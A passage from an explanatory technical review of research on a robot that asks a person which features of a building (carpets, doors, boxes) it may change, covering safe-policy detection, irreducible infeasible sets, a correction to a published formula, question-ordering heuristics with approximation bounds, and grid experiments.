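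The worst-case method can therefore also do well on average, at least if the person is equally likely to allow each feature. Zhang and colleagues' test uses a single p for every carpet, so it does not cover cases like the earlier one, where the person is far less likely to allow the carpet than the box or the door and the minimax-regret query does worse on average.

### When a door may be opened but not left open

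In another variant, doors can be revertible, meaning the agent may open one if it closes it again before the run ends. The agent can now ask two questions about d2, whether it is locked and whether it is revertible. The agent may leave a door open if it is neither locked nor revertible.

With two questions allowed, the greedy method used both on d2, because its best imaginable plan is to walk through the door and leave it open, which requires both answers. MMRQ-k selected the questions of whether d2 is locked and whether the carpet is locked. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so learning that it could leave the door open helps the robot much less than having a second way to the switch if the door turns out to be locked.

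This is the three-carpet example again, with c1 as permission to open the door, c2 as permission to leave it open, and c3 as the carpet. Zhang and colleagues found that revertible doors increased the advantage of MMRQ-k over the greedy method, but again gave no figures. The same probably holds for objects other than doors. If a person can also allow a box to move one metre but not two, or a carpet to get damp but not muddy, the agent has more questions that differ only slightly. The greedy method can then fill its query with several questions about the same object, and one refusal can make them all useless.

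## When the agent knows no safe policy

In the 2018 grid tests, a clean path always ran along the edge of the grid, so the robot could reach the switch whatever the person said. Now take away the last two routes in the switch example. A locked gate closes the long way around, and the boxes stand so close together that the robot has to push one aside to get to door d2. Three routes remain:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
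|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | c | −4 |
| Push box b1 aside, open door d2 | b1, d2 | −6 |
| Push box b2 aside, open door d2 | b2, d2 | −7 |

The robot has no permission for any of them, so it has no safe policy when it starts asking.

### Why regret needs a safe policy to start from

The regret of a query depends on what the robot does when the answers are unhelpful. In the original building, it took the long way around, with a value of −15. Without that route, an unhelpful answer leaves the robot with no policy, and so no value to compare. If the designer counts this as infinitely bad, all six two-feature queries have infinite maximum regret. For {c, d2}, the worst case is a person who would allow only b1 and d2. For {b1, d2}, it is a person who would allow only the carpet.

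A designer could instead put a finite value on leaving the switch on. With a value of −15, the three pairs that include the carpet have a maximum regret of 9, and the other three have 11. The method therefore picks a pair with the carpet, but it cannot choose among the three. The second feature in each is useless, because neither a box nor the door helps the robot without the other. The value is also hard to justify. If the designer sets it at −5, the robot prefers leaving the switch on to pushing a box aside.

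Zhang and colleagues conclude that their 2018 algorithms do not apply to this problem. Their 2020 method ignores how good the routes are until the robot knows whether it may use any of them.

### Requiring the robot to reach the goal

The linear program from 2018 can have a solution even when every route is forbidden, because standing still breaks no rule. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a loss of one point per step, standing still forever has a value of −10, and the program would return it as the safely-optimal policy.

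To exclude this, the 2020 paper adds a second requirement. The designer specifies a set of goal states, S_G, and a minimum occupancy for them, δ_G. In the switch example, the goal states are those in which the switch is off. The linear program gets one more constraint:

Σ x(s, a) ≥ δ_G, summed over all states s in S_G and all actions a

A policy now counts as safe only if it meets this constraint and changes only free features. When every route is forbidden, the robot can reach the goal states only through barred states, where its occupancy must be zero, so its occupancy in the goal states must also be zero. The program then has no solution, which is how the robot can detect that it needs to ask.

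The right value of δ_G depends on the discount factor. If γ = 1 and the run ends after one action in a goal state, the occupancy of the goal states is the probability of reaching them. Setting δ_G to 0.9 then allows a policy that fails one time in ten.

A lower γ makes a late arrival count for less, so δ_G also sets a deadline. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and δ_G = 0.1 in their experiments. If the run ends after one action in a goal state, the robot has at most 21 steps to get there, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and 0.9²² is about 0.098. If the robot can stay in the goal states forever, its occupancy there is ten times as large, so the limit rises to 43 steps.

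The shortest way across their 6 × 6 grid takes ten steps, so either limit allows some extra steps. In a larger building, however, a slow and harmless route could miss the deadline, and the robot would conclude that no safe policy exists.

With a low threshold, a policy can also qualify even if it usually fails. Where actions have random outcomes, a policy that reaches the switch in ten steps with probability 0.3 would have an occupancy of 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.105, which is just enough to meet the threshold. A designer who wants the robot to succeed nearly every time would have to set δ_G close to the occupancy of a policy that always succeeds.

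### Two ways for the questions to end

The robot asks until it has a safe policy or a proof that none exists, and it can check for both with the linear program:

- If the program has a solution with every locked and unknown feature barred, the robot has a safe policy. It follows the best one.
- If the program has no solution even with every unknown feature treated as free, no further answer can help. The robot stops and tells the person that it cannot achieve the goal safely.

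If neither holds, the robot asks about another feature. In the three-route building, the answers can lead to these situations:

| What the person has said | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|
| Carpet free | It has a safe policy, across the carpet |
| Carpet locked | Nothing yet |
| Carpet and d2 locked | No safe policy exists |
| Carpet locked, d2 free | Nothing yet |
| Carpet locked, d2 and b1 free | It has a safe policy, pushing b1 aside |
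| Carpet, b1 and b2 locked | No safe policy exists |

The robot always stops asking questions eventually, because once it has asked about every unknown feature, the two checks use the same program, which either has a solution or does not.

No safe policy exists exactly when every route on the list changes a locked feature. If some route changes none, the robot may follow it. Conversely, if any safe policy exists, the best one is a dominating policy, so it is on the list. The person can divide the four relevant features into locked and changeable in 16 ways, and 11 of them leave at least one route open. In the other five, the person forbids changing the carpet and also forbids changing either d2 or both boxes.

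### Which refusals rule out every route

The list of routes shows directly which permissions would be enough. To see which refusals would be enough to stop the robot, Zhang and colleagues use *irreducible infeasible sets*. A set of unknown features is one of these if it meets two conditions:

1. If the person locks every feature in the set and allows all the others, no safe policy exists.
2. If the person then frees any single feature in the set, a safe policy exists.

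The set {c, d2} qualifies. Locking the carpet closes one route and locking the door closes the other two. If the person frees the carpet, the robot can cross it, and if the person frees the door, the robot can push b1 aside and go through. The set {c, b1, b2} also qualifies, since freeing any one of its features opens the route that uses it.

There are no other irreducible sets. The carpet route changes only the carpet, so a set that blocks every route must include c. It must also block both box routes, which takes either d2 or both boxes. A set such as {c, b1, d2} blocks every route but fails the second condition, because every route stays blocked when b1 is freed. Every member of an irreducible set is therefore necessary, but irreducible sets can differ in size.

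A safe policy exists exactly when each irreducible infeasible set contains a free feature. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose every feature in one of the sets is locked. By the first condition, there is no safe policy even if the person allows everything else, and locking more features cannot create one.
2. Suppose no safe policy exists. Start with all the locked features and remove any whose removal leaves every route blocked. When no more can go, what remains is an irreducible infeasible set, and all of it is locked. So if no such set is entirely locked, a safe policy must exist.

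In the three-route building, the two descriptions are the same logical statement written in two ways. Reading each letter as "this feature is free", a safe policy exists if

c or (b1 and d2) or (b2 and d2)

which is equivalent to

(c or d2) and (c or b1 or b2)

While it is still asking questions, the agent has a safe policy as soon as each set contains a feature it knows to be free.

### Where these sets come from

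Zhang and colleagues took the concept from John Chinneck's 2007 book on optimization problems that have no solution. For example, no number x satisfies all three of the constraints x ≥ 3, x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 1. The irreducible infeasible sets are the pair x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2, and the pair x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 1. Dropping x ≥ 3, which is in both pairs, is the smallest change that gives the problem a solution.

The robot's linear program is infeasible for a similar reason. The constraints that can be removed are the ones that bar states in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. An engineer repairing an infeasible program looks for the fewest constraints to drop, which in the three-route building would be the carpet constraint alone, because c is in both irreducible sets. The robot has to ask before dropping that constraint, and if the person says no, it needs permission to change both the door and a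 box.

The sets also have a purely combinatorial description, which doesn't involve the linear program. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. It is *minimal* if it stops being one when any member is removed. The irreducible infeasible sets are the minimal hitting sets of the routes' feature sets, and the robot can build them one route at a time:

1. Start with a single empty set.
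2. Take the next route. Leave alone every set that already contains one of its features. Replace each of the others with several copies, each with a different feature of the route added.
3. Discard any set that contains another set on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no routes are left.

After the carpet route, the list contains only {c}. After the route with b1 and d2, it contains {c, b1} and {c, d2}. The route with b2 and d2 does not change {c, d2}, but it replaces {c, b1} with {c, b1, b2} and {c, b1, d2}. The robot discards {c, b1, d2} because it contains {c, d2}, which leaves the two correct sets, {c, d2} and {c, b1, b2}.

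The same procedure applied to {c, d2} and {c, b1, b2} gives back the three routes. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the two outcomes as a pair of covering problems. A yes covers every irreducible set that contains the feature, and the robot has a safe policy once all the sets are covered. A no covers every route that contains the feature, and no safe policy exists once all the routes are covered. In an ordinary covering problem the solver picks whatever covers most, but here the robot can only pick the question, and the person's answer determines whether it covers sets or routes.

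The number of irreducible sets varies greatly with the layout. If the clean route is closed in the fork with n carpets, each on its own route, the only irreducible set contains all n carpets, so the person has to refuse every one of them before the robot can give up. The chain, where the only route crosses all n carpets, has n irreducible sets of one carpet each, so a single refusal is enough. Ten routes that each need two features of their own give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 irreducible sets, so listing the sets can take much more work than listing the routes.

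### An error in the printed formula

The 2020 paper computes the irreducible sets with a shortcut. Let S_rel be the collection of the routes' feature sets. The paper gives the irreducible sets as

S_IIS = { Φ ⊆ Φ_rel : |Φ ∩ Φ′| = 1 for every Φ′ in S_rel }

Φ_rel is the set of all relevant features. According to this formula, an irreducible set shares exactly one feature with every route. This holds for {c, d2} and {c, b1, b2} in the three-route building. It also holds in the paper's example, where the routes {1, 2} and {1, 3} have the irreducible sets {1} and {2, 3}.

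The formula does not hold in general. Suppose three routes change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Locking features 1 and 2 blocks all three. Freeing only feature 1 opens the route {1, 3}, and freeing only feature 2 opens the route {2, 3}. The set {1, 2} therefore meets both conditions in the paper's definition, and by symmetry so do {2, 3} and {1, 3}. But the formula excludes {1, 2} because it shares two features with the first route.

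The formula gives no sets here. It requires a set to share one feature with each of the three routes, for a total of three. Each feature lies on two routes, so the total for a set of m features is 2m, which is never three. The step-by-step procedure for minimal hitting sets finds all three sets.

The mistake lies in going from "some" to "every". Zhang and colleagues explain the formula by pointing out that, when a feature in the set becomes free, it was the only locked feature on some of the routes. That is correct, and it is all that the second condition needs. The formula demands that every route have only one locked feature. The correct version has two parts:

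- Φ shares at least one feature with every route.
- For each feature in Φ, some route shares that feature with Φ and no other.

Any set that passes the printed test also passes this one, so the printed formula can leave out irreducible sets but never produces false ones. A missing set can still mislead the robot, because the 2020 algorithm crosses out an irreducible set when one of its features is found to be free, and treats an empty list as proof that a safe policy exists. With the routes {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the list is empty from the start, so the robot would stop before asking anything.

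The formula can also fail in an ordinary floor plan. Suppose a north room and a south room lie between the robot and the switch. Carpets n1 and s1 cover the entrances to the two rooms, n2 and s2 cover the exits on the switch side, and m covers the doorway between the rooms. The robot has four routes:

- {n1, n2}, through the north room
- {s1, s2}, through the south room
- {n1, m, s2}, in by the north room and out by the south room
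- {s1, m, n2}, in by the south room and out by the north room

The minimal hitting sets are {n1, s1}, {n2, s2}, {n1, m, s2} and {s1, m, n2}, but the formula gives only the first two. If the person says yes to s1 and n2, the robot crosses out both of those sets and wrongly concludes that it has a safe policy. It may enter only the south room and leave only the north one, and it cannot get from one to the other. The robot has stopped asking too early, because a yes to any one of n1, m or s2 would complete a route.

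This mistake would make the robot stop asking questions but would not lead it to dirty a carpet. To get its final policy, the robot must still solve the linear program with every locked and unknown feature barred, and it would find no solution. The two-room plan needs only walls and carpets, which the 2020 test grids also contain, so similar layouts could have occurred there. In the larger 10 × 10 grid, Zhang and colleagues checked the linear program instead of the lists. For the smaller grids, they do not specify whether the code used the formula as printed, so the mistake's effect on those results is unclear.

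The robot can tell when to stop asking from the complete list of routes, without the irreducible sets or the formula. When the person allows a feature, the algorithm deletes it from the routes' feature sets, and when the person forbids one, it deletes every route whose set contains it. If a route has no features left, the robot may follow it. If no routes are left, no safe policy exists. The irreducible sets are still useful for deciding what to ask next, and a designer should compute them for that purpose as minimal hitting sets.

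### What the robot can tell the person

In Zhang and colleagues' approach, once the robot has proved that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the person that it cannot achieve the goal safely. The person would probably want to know why, and the robot has already done most of the work needed to explain.

Suppose the person has refused permission for the carpet and for door d2. The robot could report each route with whatever stands in its way:

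| Route | Value | Refused | Not yet asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | −4 | c | none |
| Push b1 aside, open d2 | −6 | d2 | b1 |
| Push b2 aside, open d2 | −7 | d2 | b2 |

The last two columns show what each change of mind would achieve. If the person changes their mind about the carpet, the robot can go at once, but if they change their mind about the door, it still needs permission to move a box. To produce this table, the robot has to keep a copy of the original list, because the algorithm has deleted every route by this point.

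A building with fifty routes would make the table too long to read. A short alternative is a single irreducible set from among the refusals. Suppose the person refused b1 first, then c, then d2. The robot can take the refusals one at a time, treat each as free along with everything it has not asked about, and solve the linear program again:

1. With b1 free and c and d2 locked, there is still no solution, so the refusal of b1 is not needed to explain the failure. The robot leaves it out.
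2. With c free and d2 locked, there is a solution, so c stays in.
3. With d2 free and c locked, there is a solution that moves a box, so d2 stays in.

The robot can then report that refusing both the carpet and the door rules out every route, whatever the person thinks of the boxes. Finding this takes one linear program per refusal and does not require a list of routes. The report is less informative than the table because it omits that the robot would also need permission for a box if the person allowed the door.

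### What the person can do about it

The person can lift a restriction. A person who says no to the carpet may mean that the robot should take another route, without knowing that there isn't one. The model doesn't allow such conditional answers, but the person can reconsider once the robot has explained the consequences. They can also grant a narrower permission than the one they refused. Someone who will not have d2 left open may let the robot open it and close it again, which makes the door revertible in the sense of the 2018 paper.

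The person can also alter the building. If someone rolls up the carpet, the robot can cross the bare floor. If someone pushes b1 aside and opens d2, the robot can use that route without changing either, because a new run starts with the box already moved and the door already open. It would have to leave the door open, since closing it would count as a change. The person may also decide that the task isn't worth the trouble and drop it, or turn off the switch themselves.

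Other researchers would let the agent accept some damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys ways of dealing with side effects and classifies the effects partly by whether an agent can avoid them. Its example of an unavoidable side effect is a self-driving car splashing pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles. The survey notes that users may accept such effects once they learn they are unavoidable. How far an agent should go to reduce them depends on the user's tolerance, which is hard to assess when the task and the side effects are measured in different units, such as steps and stained carpets.

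Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose a method for this trade-off. The agent's first objective is to complete the task, and its second is to reduce side effects. A *slack* value limits how much of the task's reward it may give up for the second objective. The agent learns from feedback how bad each side effect is.

Suppose feedback in the three-route building sets penalties of 10 for a dirty carpet, 2 for a moved box and 1 for an opened door. With a slack of two steps, the robot can take either the carpet route or the route that pushes b1 aside, and it pushes b1 aside because that route's penalty is only 3. With no slack, it crosses the carpet. Either way it turns off the switch, even if the person objects to all three routes. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the method is unsuitable where side effects are safety-critical, because it puts the task first.

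The 2020 agent has the opposite weakness: it treats every refusal as absolute. If the switch controls a pump that is flooding the basement, a person who refused that morning to let the robot dirty the carpet would probably now allow it to stop the flood. The robot cannot make that judgement, but the person has been answering its questions, so they are normally close enough to make it. If the person has gone out, the robot waits and the basement floods.

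## Asking one feature at a time until the matter is settled

In the three-route building, the robot could begin by asking about the carpet, door d2 or one of the boxes. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is yes, it has a safe policy after one question. In the worst case, it has to ask about all four relevant features before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

Zhang and colleagues judge an order of questions by the expected number of questions the person has to answer. To compute this, the robot needs the probability p(f) that the person will call f free, for each unknown feature f. The robot treats the answers as independent, so hearing about one feature leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The quality of the route does not count, so a run that finds the seven-step route in two questions scores better than one that finds the four-step route in three.

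### Working out the best order exactly

Let D be a record of which relevant features are free, locked or still unknown, and let N(D) be the expected number of further questions under the best order. If D already settles the matter, N(D) = 0. Otherwise

N(D) = 1 + min over unknown f of [ p(f) · N(D with f free) + (1 − p(f)) · N(D with f locked) ]

The 1 counts the next question, and the bracket averages over its two possible answers. Dynamic programming can compute the values by starting from the records that settle the matter and working backwards.

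Each relevant feature has three possible statuses, so n features give 3ⁿ records. That is 81 for the switch example, 59,049 for ten relevant features and 4,782,969 for fourteen. Zhang and colleagues compare this with n!, which they give as the work needed to try every plan of questions. But n! counts only fixed orders, and four features have 24 of those. A plan that lets each answer determine the next question is a tree, and four features allow 576 trees if every branch asks about all of them. Dynamic programming therefore saves more work than the comparison with n! implies.

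*Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) studies an older form of this problem, which is to find the value of a true-or-false formula when learning each input has a cost. In one of its examples, the inputs are medical test results and the formula is true if the patient has a certain disease. The robot's formula is "c or (b1 and d2) or (b2 and d2)", and each question reveals one input.

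Simple layouts have simple exact solutions. In a fork where each route crosses one carpet, a single yes gives the robot a safe route, so it should ask first about the carpet the person is most likely to allow. In a chain, the only route crosses every carpet and a single no rules it out, so the robot should start with the carpet the person is most likely to refuse.

### Following the likeliest route

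The robot could pursue whichever route the person is most likely to allow. For each route, it multiplies the probabilities that the person will allow each change it still needs permission to make. It takes the route with the highest product and asks about the feature on that route that the person is most likely to let it change. Zhang and colleagues call this heuristic *most-likely-policy*, and they use the earlier four-feature example to show how it can go wrong.

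One route there changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The person allows feature 1 with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. Both routes have probability 0.3, so the robot starts with feature 2 or 3, whichever way it breaks the tie. Suppose it starts with 2:

- If the person says yes (0.6), the robot asks about feature 1, and either answer settles the matter. This takes two questions.
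- If the person says no (0.4), the robot asks about feature 3. A second no (0.4) settles the matter after two questions. A yes (0.6) means that it also has to ask about feature 1, which makes three.

The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions. Starting with feature 1 is better. A no ends the questioning, because both routes need that feature. After a yes, the robot asks about feature 2 and, if the person refuses, about feature 3. The average is then 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions, the lowest possible.

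The most-likely-policy heuristic ignores what the robot learns from a refusal. A refusal can be as useful as a permission to a robot that may have to prove that no safe policy exists.

### Scoring both answers

Zhang and colleagues' *set-cover heuristic* counts the progress that either answer would bring. The robot keeps a list of routes and a list of irreducible infeasible sets, which are the smallest groups of refusals that rule out every route. When it asks whether feature f may change, it crosses off the sets that contain f if the answer is yes, and the routes that change f if the answer is no. It stops when either list is empty.

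Let A be the number of irreducible sets left and A(f) the number of those that contain f. Let B be the number of routes left and B(f) the number of those that change f. The robot asks about the feature with the highest score:

score(f) = p(f) · A(f)/A + (1 − p(f)) · B(f)/B

A feature's score is the share of the irreducible sets that the robot expects to cross off by asking about it, plus the share of the routes that it expects to cross off. In the small example, the irreducible sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about feature 1 first, which is the right choice.

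In the three-route building, the irreducible sets are {c, d2} and {c, b1, b2}. Suppose that the person allows each feature with probability 0.5:

| First question | Score | Expected questions if the robot continues in the best order |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet, c | 0.67 | 1.875 |
| Door, d2 | 0.58 | 2.375 |
| Either box | 0.42 | 2.625 |

The robot asks about the carpet first and stops if the answer is yes. After a no, the door scores 0.75 and each box 0.5, so it asks about the door. A second no proves that no safe policy exists. If the person allows the door, the robot asks about one box and then, if necessary, the other. It needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three or four an eighth of the time each, for an average of 1.875. The recursion above gives the same figure, so no order has a lower average.

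The choice of first question depends on the probabilities. Suppose the designer who believed that the person would allow the carpet with probability 0.02 also gives the door and each box a probability of 0.95. The door now scores 0.51, each box 0.49 and the carpet 0.35. Starting with the door takes 2.05 questions on average, compared with 2.96 when starting with the carpet.

### Estimating how many questions remain

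The set-cover heuristic can still choose badly, because its score does not depend on which outcome is more likely. Zhang and colleagues show this with the same two routes and new probabilities, 0.9 for feature 1 and 0.1 for features 2 and 3. Feature 1 scores 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the robot starts with feature 1. The person usually says yes, which leaves two features that the person will probably refuse. The robot asks 2.71 questions on average.

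A safe policy exists only 17 per cent of the time here, so the robot should try to prove that there is none. If it asks about feature 2 and then, after a refusal, about feature 3, it will be refused both times in 81 per cent of cases, which proves that no safe policy exists. On average, it asks 2.09 questions.

The *inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic* finds this order by estimating how much work each answer would leave. Let P(safe) be the probability, given the answers so far, that a safe policy exists, and let P(none) = 1 − P(safe). The estimate for a record D is

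E(D) = P(safe) · A / max over f of [p(f) · A(f)] + P(none) · B / max over f of [(1 − p(f)) · B(f)]

In the first term, the denominator is the most irreducible sets that the robot can expect to cross off with one question. If a safe policy exists, it has to cross off all A of them. The second term does the same for the routes. The robot then asks about the feature with the lowest expected estimate:

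p(f) · E(D with f free) + (1 − p(f)) · E(D with f locked)

Suppose the robot asks about feature 1 and the answer is yes. One irreducible set is left, {2, 3}, and two routes, one now needing only feature 2 and the other only feature 3. P(safe) is 0.19, so E = 0.19 × 1/0.1 + 0.81 × 2/0.9 = 1.9 + 1.8 = 3.7. A no would settle the matter, so the expected estimate for feature 1 is 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33. The same calculation for feature 2 gives 1.21, which is lower, so the robot asks about feature 2 first.

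The robot's estimate of 3.7 more questions is nearly twice the 1.9 it would actually need on average. Each term alone is a lower limit on the number of questions remaining, but the robot adds them, and one question can make progress on both lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is not necessarily a lower limit. A designer could instead use the larger of the two terms, which is still a lower limit.

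The heuristic also takes more computation. To find P(safe), the robot considers every way the person could divide the features it has not asked about, which for fourteen features is 16,384 ways. It repeats this for both answers to each question it is considering.

### Why the robot counts irreducible sets

Both heuristics choose the next question without planning the ones after it. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe when such short-sighted choices can be trusted. They consider an agent that picks items one at a time and learns the state of each after picking it. In their example, someone installs sensors one by one and sees whether each works before placing the next.

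Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from picking item e after observations ψ. A measure of progress is *adaptive submodular* if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and perhaps more

An item's expected gain can shrink as the agent learns more, but never grow. For example, a new sensor adds less area when working sensors already cover most of the room.

The most natural measure of the robot's progress, whether it has a safe route yet, lacks this property. Suppose the person has refused the carpet. While the robot knows nothing about the door, permission to move b1 does not give it a safe route. Once the person allows the door, asking about b1 has an even chance of completing a route, so the gain from asking rises from 0 to 0.5. Golovin and Krause call such effects synergies, and point out that a suitable substitute measure may avoid them.

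The number of irreducible sets is such a substitute. Once the carpet is refused, the sets are {d2} and {b1, b2}. Asking about b1 crosses off an expected 0.5 sets, whether or not the robot has heard about the door. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of irreducible sets crossed off and the number of routes crossed off are both adaptive submodular. For the irreducible sets, the expected gain from asking about f is p(f) times the number of remaining sets that contain f. This gain cannot rise, because p(f) is fixed and the number of remaining sets cannot increase.

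### What the property guarantees

The *greedy* rule always picks the item with the largest expected gain. If the measure is adaptive submodular and the agent can always reach the target, the expected number of items the rule picks is within a bounded factor of the minimum. The robot's two lists do not meet the condition about the target, because the robot can cross off every irreducible set only if a safe policy exists and every route only if none does, and it does not know in advance which is the case.

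Zhang and colleagues note that a robot that knew the outcome could be greedy on the corresponding list. This still needs some care, because knowing the outcome changes the probabilities. In the three-route building with even chances, learning that a safe policy exists raises the carpet's probability from 1/2 to 8/11. If the carpet were then refused, the door would be certain to be free, so the answers would no longer be independent.

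Instead, they combined the two lists into one score. They expected the resulting order to be close to the best one when all the probabilities are near 0 or 1, but found it hard to give a guarantee for probabilities in between, and left a performance bound for future work.

A bound for the set-cover heuristic does follow from the work of Deshpande and colleagues. They use a construction by Guillory and Bilmes that merges two goals into one by multiplying what remains of each. For the robot, this is the product A × B, which falls to zero exactly when one of the lists is empty. Asking about every feature always empties one of them, so the drop in the product has a target that the robot can always reach.

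The greedy rule for this measure turns out to be the set-cover heuristic:

1. If the person says yes to f, A falls by A(f), so the product falls by A(f) · B.
2. If the person says no, B falls by B(f), so the product falls by A · B(f).
3. The expected drop is p(f) · A(f) · B + (1 − p(f)) · A · B(f), which equals A · B · score(f).
4. A · B is the same for every question the robot could ask next, so the question with the highest score also has the largest expected drop.

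In the three-route building, the product starts at 2 × 3 = 6. Asking about the carpet removes 4 on average, the door 3.5, and a box 2.5. Dividing these by 6 gives the scores in the table.

The bound on the greedy rule therefore applies to the set-cover heuristic if the answers are independent, the lists are complete, and any sets or routes that become identical as the robot deletes features from them are still counted separately. The argument does not cover the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic.

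### The corrected bound

In a 2011 journal article, Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy rule's expected cost is at most 1 + ln Q times the best possible, where Q is the target and progress is measured in whole numbers. Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out an error in the proof in 2017. Golovin and Krause then posted a revised version with the weaker factor (1 + ln Q)², so the original bound had no valid proof when Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared in 2020.

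Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy proved this bound for independent items in *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021). When progress is measured in whole numbers, they give the slightly smaller factor H(Q) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Q.

The original claim is false if the items can be correlated. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, gave an example with four items and Q = 1. Three of the items depend on overlapping pairs of hidden coin tosses, and the fourth always succeeds but costs more. Since ln 1 = 0, the original and squared bounds both imply that the greedy rule is optimal here, but it costs at least 15 per cent more than the best policy. A computer search found a case where it costs at least 30 per cent more. The valid bound for correlated items is 4 × (1 + ln Q), which Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan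 (2022) had already proved in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*.

This larger factor still requires adaptive submodularity, which can fail when answers are correlated. Suppose the person treats both boxes alike. Before the robot asks anything, a question about b2 is expected to cross off 0.5 routes. After the person refuses b1, they are certain to refuse b2 as well, so the expected gain from the same question grows to one route, which violates adaptive submodularity.

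The bound is not useful for buildings as small as the examples. For the three-route building, Q = 6 and H(6) = 2.45, so the bound allows 2.45 × 1.875 ≈ 4.6 questions, although there are only four relevant features. Large buildings can have the same problem. Ten routes that each need two features of their own have 1,024 irreducible sets, so Q = 10,240 and the factor is 9.8. But every order is already within a factor of 10 of the best, because no order needs more than 20 questions and the best needs at least two. Deshpande and colleagues prove that no other submodular measure could have a small target in this layout. The layout does have an exact polynomial-time algorithm, because no two routes share a feature.

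The greedy bounds also extend to cases where some questions take more effort to answer than others. The robot then divides each score by the effort its question takes. If the person had to telephone the owner of the carpet, and this took as much effort as two ordinary questions, the carpet's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.33 and the robot would start with the door.

Al-Thani and colleagues also bound the higher moments of the cost, which matter to a person who particularly dislikes long runs of questions. The greedy rule's average squared cost is within a factor of 27 × (1 + ln Q)² of the lowest that any policy can achieve.

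The designer's probabilities will rarely be exact. Golovin and Krause observe that an agent whose computed gains are wrong by at most a factor α still picks an item whose true gain is within that factor of the best. Weitzman and Sabato (2024), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Maximization*, prove that if the best policy needs N questions on average and such an agent never asks more than n, the agent needs at most (αN + 1) · log(nQ) + 2 questions. The error multiplies only the term that contains N, so moderately wrong probabilities weaken the guarantee without making it useless.

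### The small-grid experiments

Because the bounds are loose, the evidence that the heuristics come close to the best order is mainly experimental. Zhang and colleagues used a variation of their 2018 carpet grid, again 6 × 6 but with five randomly placed walls. Besides the exact method, they compared these rules:

| Rule | The robot asks about the feature with |
|---|---|
| Set-cover | the highest score |
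| Irreducible sets only | the highest p(f) · A(f) |
| Routes only | the highest (1 − p(f)) · B(f) |
| Inverse-coverage-ratio | the lowest expected estimate |
| Most-likely-policy | the highest p(f) on the likeliest route |
| Towards a safe policy | the highest p(f) · P(safe, given f free) |
| Towards a proof of none | the highest (1 − p(f)) · P(none, given f locked) |
| Probability-maximization | the highest sum of the two preceding quantities |

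The first experiment varied the number of carpets from 10 to 14, gave each carpet a random probability between 0 and 1, and ran 200 trials for each setting. Both of Zhang and colleagues' main heuristics came close to the exact method and needed fewer questions than the simpler rules. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer and took only slightly more computing time than the other. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question.

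A robot that pauses for 41 seconds before each question would be annoying but usable. The larger problem is that each additional relevant carpet triples the number of records. At that rate, the robot would need more than eight hours per question with 20 relevant carpets.

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of carpets at 14 and drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, from 0–0.5 up to 0.5–1. The two main heuristics stayed closest to the exact method across all the ranges. The rule that counts only irreducible sets did well when the person was likely to allow most carpets, and the rule that counts only routes did well when the person was likely to refuse. A designer who knows that a person is very permissive or very strict could therefore use the corresponding simpler rule.

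Probability-maximization nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but did much worse in some of the narrower ranges. The three-route building may show why. Suppose the carpet is free with probability 0.8, and the door and boxes with probability 0.95 each. A safe policy almost certainly exists, so P(safe, given f free) is close to 1 for every feature, and the rule favours the feature most likely to be free. The robot therefore asks about the door first and needs 2.05 questions on average. Starting with the carpet would take 1.40, because a yes there completes a route. The set-cover heuristic would start with the carpet, which it scores at 0.87 against 0.51 for the door.

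### The larger grid

The last test used the 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, and the robot chose its questions from the partial lists it could build in five seconds. The results followed a similar pattern, and the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the baseline.

The exact method was infeasible at this size, so the baseline was an *oracle* that already knows the person's wishes and asks the fewest questions needed to establish the outcome. No real robot could do as well. In the three-route building with even chances, the oracle needs 1.56 questions on average, while the best order needs 1.875. If the person allows only the door and one box, for example, the oracle asks about those two and skips the carpet.

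The gap can be much wider. Deshpande and colleagues give an example equivalent to a fork with no clean route, where the first carpet has probability 1/2 of being allowed, the second 1/3, the third 1/4, and so on. With 40 carpets, the oracle needs 1.95 questions on average. The best order needs 4.28, because the agent has to ask about the carpets one by one until the person allows one. So in the 10 × 10 grid, an unknown part of the gap between a heuristic and the oracle could not be closed by any order of questions.

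## What the method assumes about the person and the feature list

The question counts in these tests come from simulations in which the person always answers correctly, the robot's list contains every feature the person cares about, and only the robot changes the grid. Any of these conditions may fail in a real building. Some failures only add extra steps, while others invalidate the safety guarantee.

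### Harms that have no feature

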